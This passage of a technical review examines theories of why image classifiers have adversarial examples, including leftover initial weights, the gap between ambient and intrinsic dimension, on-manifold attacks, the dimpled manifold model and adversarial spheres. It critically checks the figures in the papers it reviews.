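A boundary can also come close in empty directions without any overfitting, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved. Suppose that inputs have D values and that all training images lie in a linear subspace, with g directions perpendicular to it. The network has m hidden neurons and computes

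N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. Each entry of the weight vector wᵢ starts as a random number with variance 1/D. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, so training changes only the wᵢ.

For a single training image x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x, so gradient descent only adds multiples of training images to wᵢ. Since these images have no component in the g empty directions, training leaves the components of wᵢ in those directions at their random initial values. These components affect the score only when a perturbation moves an image out of the subspace.

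To see how strongly, take an image for which k of the m neurons are active, meaning that their input is positive. Each active neuron contributes a random vector of length about √(g/D), multiplied by ±1/√m, to the network's gradient in the empty directions. Independent random vectors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the sum has a length of about √(kg/(mD)). Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least

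√(kg / (2mD))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−g/16). If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions are empty, this lower bound is 0.5.

A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby boundary, because the gradient may change along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation in the empty directions that flips the prediction. Its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/g),

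where k′ is the number of active neurons that push the score towards the other class. Training practically stops once the scores are moderately large, while the length of an image grows with √D. For images with the smallest scores, the perturbation therefore becomes small relative to the image as D increases. Its direction is the same for every image, so it is a universal perturbation like those studied by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

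The second theorem requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²D). For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient theorem does not need it.

The dimension of the data also has only a modest effect. The factor √(D/g) is 1.41 when half the directions are empty and about 1 when nearly all are. On CIFAR-10, 98 principal components explain 90% of the variance and 216 explain 95%. Using the smaller set as the data subspace instead of the larger one would change the factor by only 2%.

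Training with smaller initial weights or with L2 regularisation (weight decay) reduces the leftover weights. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of β instead of 1/√D, the gradient in the empty directions is at most β√(2kg/m). With β = 1/(√2·D), this is at most 1/√D, so an attacker would need a perturbation about as long as the image itself to change a score of 1. L2 regularisation with step size η and penalty strength λ multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and so by (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps.

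Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components, and attacked 200 images. Reducing the first layer's initial weights increased the distance to the boundary in the empty directions and for unrestricted attacks, but barely changed it within the data subspace. In this setting, weights left over from initialization caused much of the vulnerability.

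Leftover initial weights are a less convincing explanation for adversarial examples in ordinary image classifiers. With a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.0005, both common settings, 78,000 steps would shrink these weights to 2% of their initial size, yet networks trained in roughly this way still have adversarial examples. The proof also assumes that every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. Convolutional networks share their filter weights across the image, so training changes those weights even if the image border is always black.

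CIFAR-10 has no completely empty directions either, though some are nearly empty. In a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the weight along a principal component by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the variance along that component. The last 1,024 components have so little variance that removing two thirds of an initial weight there would take more than 100,000 steps. Deep networks can learn faster than this. Prach and Lampert trained one to 39% accuracy on those components alone.

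Leftover weights are random and about equally large in every direction, so they should spread a perturbation evenly over the low-variance components, with no peak in the middle of the ranking. Mouton found that each component's share of the perturbation peaks in the middle band, which suggests that learned weights are responsible.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights matter only if training stops early. As training continues, the learned weights keep growing and the leftover ones become negligible in comparison. They argue that a vulnerability remains even then, because of the gap g = D − d between the ambient dimension D (the number of input values) and the intrinsic dimension d (the number of directions in which the data vary locally).

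In their model, each class consists of one or more clusters. Images within a cluster vary mainly along d directions that all clusters share. Each cluster has its own random offset, with variance τ² in each of the D directions. A two-layer network trained to convergence classifies new images from these clusters correctly with high probability, but two kinds of perturbation can fool it. On-manifold perturbations stay within the d shared directions, and off-manifold perturbations use the other g directions. The table shows how the upper bounds on the sizes of these perturbations grow, up to constant factors, for a fixed number of clusters and a fixed balance of classes.

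| Perturbation | Euclidean length | Largest change to any input value |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | √(d / (2 + τ²)) | (√d + τ√(2 log 2d)) / (2 + τ²) |
| Off-manifold | d / √(gτ²) | d√(2 log 2g) / (gτ) |

In Euclidean length, the off-manifold bound is no tighter than the on-manifold one. If τ² = d/D, which is about as large as the assumptions allow, both are of order √d for large D. Smaller offsets make the off-manifold bound larger. Both are upper bounds, so they do not show which boundary is closer.

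The clear difference is in the last column, where the off-manifold bound goes to zero as the gap grows. But a perturbation of fixed length changes each pixel less when it is spread over more pixels, whatever its direction. In a simulation by Haldar and colleagues, the largest change needed for an on-manifold attack also approached zero, which they attribute to how they generated the d directions.

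The term "off-manifold" is also a little misleading here. All images in a cluster have the same label and the same offset, so the offset helps predict the label. The off-manifold attack moves along a sum of these offsets, each signed according to its cluster's label. The network is vulnerable in that direction because it learned a real signal, much like a non-robust feature. If τ² = d/D, the offsets are about as long as the vectors to the cluster centres, so the direction may not have low variance.

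The experiments on real images are more informative. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases D but leaves all distances between images unchanged. A border three pixels wide raises D from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, convolutional networks became easier to fool, and the Euclidean length of the required perturbation fell before levelling off. Because the digits were unchanged, this is good evidence that extra input dimensions can make a network more vulnerable.

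They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while a local version of PCA estimated the intrinsic dimension at 12 every time. The networks were more vulnerable at higher resolutions, although all were about 99% accurate. However, the larger photographs also contain more fine detail, which the networks may have learned to use.

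A larger gap does not always make a classifier more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation, which multiplies the number of input values by 51. The perturbation needed to fool a linear SVM on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the images themselves. They had also added slight random noise to every pixel, which gives the new directions some variance, so large weights there would cause errors during training.

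### On-manifold adversarial examples

Testing directly whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore created FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Each image has 784 pixels, but for a given letter and typeface only six numbers determine it.

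They attacked convolutional networks by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they searched for the closest image that the generator could produce with the same letter and typeface. The closest image was almost always the original, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. For EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image with a flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. They found the same result for 3,837 adversarial examples.

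However, a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Its component perpendicular to a six-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional space would average about 99.6% of its full length, or about 97% for a 50-dimensional subspace. The measurements show that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but they don't show that networks are more sensitive in the directions that lead off it.

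Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such a preference. If a well-trained network has almost zero loss everywhere on the manifold near an image, the loss does not change along the manifold, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. Attacks that follow the gradient therefore leave the manifold. This holds only approximately for a network that still makes mistakes on natural images.

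Adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing the inputs to an image generator instead of the pixels. For datasets without a known generator, they trained one for each class, so that a change would be unlikely to alter the true label. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they involve meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

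Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as generalization errors, because such images could have appeared in the test set. They trained five networks for each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also improved test accuracy on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. On Fashion-MNIST, whose manifold is harder to approximate, the benefit mostly disappeared.

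Mouton's constrained and ordinary input margins show the same contrast. A weakness of Stutz and colleagues' experiment is that the ordinary attacks were very strong. They succeeded almost 100% of the time on fully connected networks, whatever the test error, so they could hardly have revealed an improvement in robustness. Stutz and colleagues also compared the average size of the perturbations for photographs of faces, which can vary even when almost every attack succeeds, and reached the same conclusion.

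### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the image manifold, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's scores change steeply in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. An adversarial perturbation only has to push an image perpendicular to the manifold and across the nearby boundary.

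In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary runs alongside the manifold almost everywhere, whereas in the simplest picture of tilting it cuts across the manifold at an angle. The model also explains adversarial training differently, as mainly deepening the dimples.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a plane in three-dimensional space. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This agrees with the model, but the distance alone does not show whether the boundary runs along the manifold or cuts through it.

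In a separate experiment, they trained for each dataset an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them, and made small changes to the code to find the local directions of the manifold. They split adversarial perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts and ran attacks restricted to each set of directions. The next table gives the lengths of the restricted perturbations as multiples of the unrestricted length.

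| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Perturbation length divided by the length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.50 |
| The same ratio for a random perturbation | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length of on-manifold perturbation | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Length of off-manifold perturbation | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Shamir and colleagues stress that boundaries are up to six times closer off the manifold than on it. But the off-manifold attack can use 95% to 98% of all directions. If a network with a flat boundary were equally sensitive to all directions, the boundary would be 4.9 to 7 times as far away on the manifold as it is when all directions are allowed, and only 1% to 2% farther away off the manifold. By this standard, only the CIFAR-10 network is more sensitive to off-manifold directions than expected,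 and only slightly. The MNIST network is about twice as sensitive to on-manifold directions as expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier can already do well on MNIST.

The flat-boundary formula fits these distances well, since the inverse squares of the on-manifold and off-manifold distances add up to within 2% of the inverse square of the full distance. The small effect of the on-manifold part therefore needs no special explanation. Shamir and colleagues found that it accounts for 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the class scores on the three datasets, while the ratios in the table would imply about 7%, 3% and 3% for a flat boundary.

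The autoencoder's manifold is also too far from the images to show that the boundary stays close to the true manifold, although it may still give roughly the right local directions. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted perturbations had average lengths of about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. A typical CIFAR-10 image was 26 times as far from its reconstruction as from an adversarial example. The mean squared errors in the same appendix imply smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, so one set of figures must be wrong, but even the smaller distances exceed the perturbations for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

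The model also provides another explanation for the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to classify ordinary images by training on perturbed images with apparently wrong labels. Suppose the classes are cats and guacamole, and perturbations push cats down through the boundary and guacamole up through it. A new network is trained on the lowered cats labelled "guacamole" and the raised guacamole labelled "cat". According to Shamir and colleagues, its boundary first closely follows the warped surface that these images form and then bends back slightly, ending up close to the original network's boundary.

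This explanation depends heavily on the clinging phase. A flat boundary at the height of the original manifold would also separate the relabelled images perfectly, since those above it are labelled "cat" and those below it "guacamole". But ordinary test images would then lie on the boundary, and the network would classify them no better than chance. This problem doesn't arise in the account based on non-robust features, in which the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible.

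### PCA as an approximation to the manifold

Moving any image in a direction in which the data have no variance takes it off the manifold, and PCA can identify such directions with certainty. For all other directions, variance is a less reliable guide to whether a move leaves the manifold, because PCA fits a single flat subspace to the whole dataset, while the manifold can curve.

A perturbation can follow the highest-variance directions in a dataset and still move an image off the data manifold. For example, suppose a dataset contains every image made by lighting one pixel in a row of 32 black pixels. Each image is fully described by one number, the position of the lit pixel, yet PCA finds 31 components with equal variance. Faintly lighting a second pixel moves an image mostly within these components, but no image in the dataset has two lit pixels.

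There is a similar discrepancy for photographs. Haldar and colleagues used three methods to estimate the local intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 and got values between 9 and 32, far fewer than the 98 components needed for 90% of the variance. At any given image, most directions in the span of those components must therefore lead off the manifold. Many of the blacked-out or discoloured images that Mouton found at the boundary along the top five components were probably off the manifold too. They show that the boundary is far away along those components, but not necessarily along the manifold.

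An on-manifold adversarial example can have large coefficients on components that PCA ranks near the bottom. For instance, moving an object slightly to one side produces another natural photograph, but it changes the edges and fine texture, and therefore the low-variance components.

For CIFAR-10, it is unclear whether the smallest perturbations leave the manifold in a meaningful sense. Natural variation along the last 1,024 components has a typical length of about 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.1 is often enough to flip the prediction, and if it is spread evenly across all components, it adds only about 0.06 along those 1,024. If the manifold is a thin surface, most photographs therefore lie farther from it than from the decision boundary.

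## Explanations based on the number of directions

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the number of directions a perturbation can use rather than to how much the data vary along them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it can change in 3,072 perpendicular directions, and small effects along each can add up. If the boundary is flat and lies 5.5 away along every principal component, a perturbation of size 0.1 that combines them all can reach it. Because the distance is the same along every component, ranking the components by variance would not help find the directions in which a network is most vulnerable.

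### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a dataset in which every direction has the same variance. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere the point is on.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. Yet a search along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so these adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

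Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the inner sphere cannot be far from most points. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of an n-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. Errors are farthest from the average point when they form a single cap around a pole. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach nearly that far.

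In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only about doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models with three architectures, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to this limit.

One of these architectures has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, and classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside this range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a small coordinate along every axis, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards an axis with a coefficient outside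 the range. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients ended up within the range and the adversarial examples disappeared.

A large number of dimensions is therefore not enough to make a network vulnerable. The theorem also assumes that the model makes some errors and that the data are spread evenly in all directions, but photographs are far from evenly spread.

### Attacks confined to fewer dimensions

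*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tests the effect of the number of directions by confining attacks to random subspaces of different sizes. For a subspace V of the input space X, the success rate increases with

ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q).

Here ε is the largest perturbation allowed in the ℓp norm, and q is defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. For Euclidean length, p and q are both 2, which gives the same square root as the random-subspace baseline. If the limit applies to each pixel's change, p is infinite and q is 1.

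Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 can change only a random quarter of the 3,072 values, each by up to 8/255. The formula predicts that it will succeed about as often as an attack that can change every value by up to 2/255. This is easy to check for a linear classifier with weights of equal size, because changing a quarter of the values shifts the score a quarter as much as changing all of them by the same amount. If the limit is on Euclidean length instead, the attack can make larger changes to the values it is allowed to change, so the shift is half as large as when it can change all of them.

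(With a limit on each pixel value, this exponent applies to subspaces that consist of selected pixel values. Principal components spread a change over the whole image, and for random subspaces that do the same, the reduction is closer to the square root.)

The success rate dropped sharply only when the attack could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. This is probably because attacks are usually allowed to go much farther than the nearest boundary. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away, an attack of length 0.5 needs to use only 4% of the dimensions.

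The formula shows why bands of principal components must have equal dimensions to be comparable. For a classifier with a flat boundary that is equally sensitive to all 3,072 components, the margins within the top 16, middle 700 and lowest 2,356 components are 13.9, 2.1 and 1.1 times the full margin. The boundary looks 12 times as close in the lowest band as in the top one, but only because the lowest band has more components.

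The formula describes random subspaces, and the paper notes that particular subspaces of the same size can do better. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob et al., 2023) gives sufficient conditions for small adversarial perturbations to exist within a low-dimensional subspace, and shows that neural networks meet them in some practical settings.

Counting adversarial directions can also be misleading, because a single nearby boundary produces many of them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimates how many mutually perpendicular directions are adversarial for an image by treating the network's loss as linear nearby. Similarly, if a flat boundary is at distance m, a perturbation of length ε crosses it only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least m/ε. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most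 1, so at most (ε/m)² of them can be adversarial. If m is 0.1 and ε is 1, up to 100 directions can be adversarial, even though the network's output depends on only one direction.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class extends in far too many directions. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. In most of their experiments, they define it as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9.

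They sample the set by adjusting random noise until the class probability passes the threshold, and estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ along the samples' own principal components:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the samples vary equally along k components and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more similar as the dimension increases. The method underestimates the dimension when it is high, so its results are treated as lower bounds.

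The table compares the participation ratios of images that a model accepts with those of photographs of the same kind. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, a minimum similarity score replaces the probability threshold.

| Model | Input values | Photographs | Images accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 |
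| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 250 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 |

For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

According to Salvatore and colleagues, a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small perturbation can reach it. They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional sets would be more robust and that random images would be farther from those sets. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed widely in robustness, and ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes, with participation ratios of 80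 to 140, looked like deer, dogs or horses, while almost all other samples looked like noise.

The dimension estimates behind this correlation depend heavily on the starting images. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples per class for CIFAR-10. A million unadjusted noise images would have an estimated participation ratio of 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or about 3,063. The standard network's 3,060 is almost the same because a slight change to the noise is enough to make this network confident. For images with 150,528 values, a million noise images would give about 131,000, which is close to the ResNet-50 result. Starting from images of a single colour might give much lower numbers.

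This also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. When a network is robust, the search has to move farther from the noise, and the larger changes replace more of the noise's random variation with patterns that the network responds to strongly. The participation ratio could therefore fall because the boundary is far away, even if the dimension does not affect the distance.

Strictly speaking, the set of images that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9 has the full 3,072 dimensions unless it is empty, because the network's output changes continuously and a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. The set of images that people recognise as cats also has the full 3,072 dimensions, since a photograph of a cat with faint noise still shows a cat. Comparing a network's set with a collection of clean photographs therefore exaggerates the difference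 between networks and people.

A set can also have many dimensions without being close to most images. Salvatore and colleagues model it as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, with a random centre and an average radius R (the root mean square of its half-axes). The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With the radii used in the simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. This drop depends on size as well as dimension, since a full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would have a squared distance of 468, compared with 512 for a single point. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is about 70 times the typical distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest boundary of a standard network.

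Individual networks also show that high dimension does not rule out robustness. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 43%, with participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The ratio for frogs was only slightly lower than those of the standard network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%.

An earlier method gave the opposite correlation, with higher-dimensional class regions in networks that were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated the dimension of a class region by choosing random subspaces through a training image and measuring how many dimensions a subspace needed before it contained an image that the network assigned to the class with a probability of 50%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 were enough for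 every class, which implies that each class region has more than 3,000 dimensions. Larger training sets and wider networks increased the dimension.

The two results are compatible, since Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness in that comparison. But the results make it hard to call high dimension a defect in itself, because a network that generalizes well should accept many variations of an image.

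### The same images with more pixels

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the number of input values while keeping the subject of each image the same. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The networks had to identify the seed, the dish or the image generator. They trained four architectures with and without three defences at each resolution, for a total of 192 networks.

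For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which an attack fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. It also gives the Euclidean length of the change, found by multiplying the figure by the number of pixel values and taking the square root.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
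|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated images | 0.0000711 | 0.0000033 | 0.93 | 1.25 |

The change per pixel value fell by a factor of 6 to 22, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension increases. But the Euclidean distance to the boundary increased in all three datasets. Results for undefended networks were mixed. For ResNet-50, the length of the change rose from 0.41 to 0.91 on food but fell from 0.29 to 0.16 on generated images.

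Which measure is fairer depends on what effect one expects the extra pixels to have. When image width increases from 64 to 400 pixels, the image vectors become about 6.25 times as long. If the networks responded only to patterns already visible at 64 pixels, the distance to the boundary should grow by the same factor. For the most robust networks, it grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7, so the higher-resolution networks must either be sensitive to some of the added detail as well or be more sensitive to the coarse patterns.

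The CLIP-based classifiers allow a tighter comparison, because they use the same fixed image encoder at every resolution and resize all images to 224 by 224 pixels. If the attack changes the image before resizing, a 64-pixel image gives it only about 8% of the encoder's 150,528 input dimensions, while a 256-pixel image gives it nearly all of them. For a random 8% and a flat boundary, the mean squared change would have to be 12 times as large. Without defences, it was 3.6 times as large for food and 10 times as large for generated images. More directions made the attack easier, but for food the coarse directions already available at 64 pixels were much more effective than average. (The comparison is approximate, since the 64-pixel images are blurrier and each resolution had its own final layers.)

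Forcing a network to predict a specific wrong class took only moderately larger perturbations than causing any misclassification. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change was on average 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, which corresponds to perturbations 1.5 to 2 times as long. This fits the idea that a typical image is close to the regions of many classes.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, had proved that they are for some data distributions, even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose a class takes up less than half of the cube of possible images, and its probability density never exceeds U times that of a uniform distribution. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting a typo, a random image from that class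 is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with a probability of at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is more than 99%, however many pixels the images have. But the guarantee disappears if U is large enough, which happens when a class is concentrated in a small part of the cube.

To estimate how concentrated real classes are, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged each class with flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies, then fitted a box around it, aligned with its principal components. For the seeds, the geometric mean of a box's sides was about 0.45 at 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 pixels. The classes are so concentrated that at 32 pixels the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for typical changes of about half the full pixel range, so it cannot explain why much smaller perturbations work.

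Each side of a box measures how far the images extend along one principal component, so the shrinking boxes mean that higher resolutions add mostly low-variance directions. Raising the resolution therefore increases both the number of directions and the share with low variance, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks' architecture causes the trend.

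Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels, which adds no new detail. They found no fundamental link between dimension and robustness in this case, and argued that the data distribution is the main cause of vulnerability.

### Different directions in the same number of dimensions

If only the number of directions mattered, the location of a model's errors would make no difference for images of a fixed size. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two artificial error regions, each consisting of all images beyond a cut-off along one principal component. For the top component, they set the cut-off so that the region contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance to it was 6.59. For a low-variance component, the region contained 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance was 0.084. Although both regions are in the same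 784-dimensional space, the one with a hundredth of the errors is 78 times as close.

Trained networks also differ in ways that the number of dimensions cannot explain. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. An adversarially trained network from other researchers had twice the error rate, but its average distance was about 5.0.

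Variance explains why the bound for the spheres is so much stricter. For normally distributed data, the errors of a classifier with error rate μ can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) times the standard deviation along the top component away on average. On a sphere of radius 1, the standard deviation is 1/√n in every direction, which gives the bound that Gilmer and colleagues proved. Adding dimensions to the sphere brings errors closer because the same total variance is divided among more directions. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation along the top component is at least 2.9 if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the images were normally distributed, a classifier with an error rate of 5% could therefore have errors about 4.8 away on average. The boundaries of standard networks are around 0.1 away, so the geometry of the data does not require them to be that close.

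The number of directions can matter even when the variance does not change. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders with no variance to MNIST digits, which made convolutional networks easier to fool. But Tanay and colleagues made an SVHN network far more vulnerable without adding any dimensions.

For a flat boundary, the formula for adding margins includes both the number of directions and the network's sensitivity to them. If a band has k components and the boundary is at distance a along each, the band contributes k/a² to the inverse square of the full margin. The network's sensitivity determines a. The top band of CIFAR-10 has 16 components and the lowest has 2,356, so the two bands contribute equally when the boundary is about 12 times as far away along each of the lowest components as along each of the top ones.
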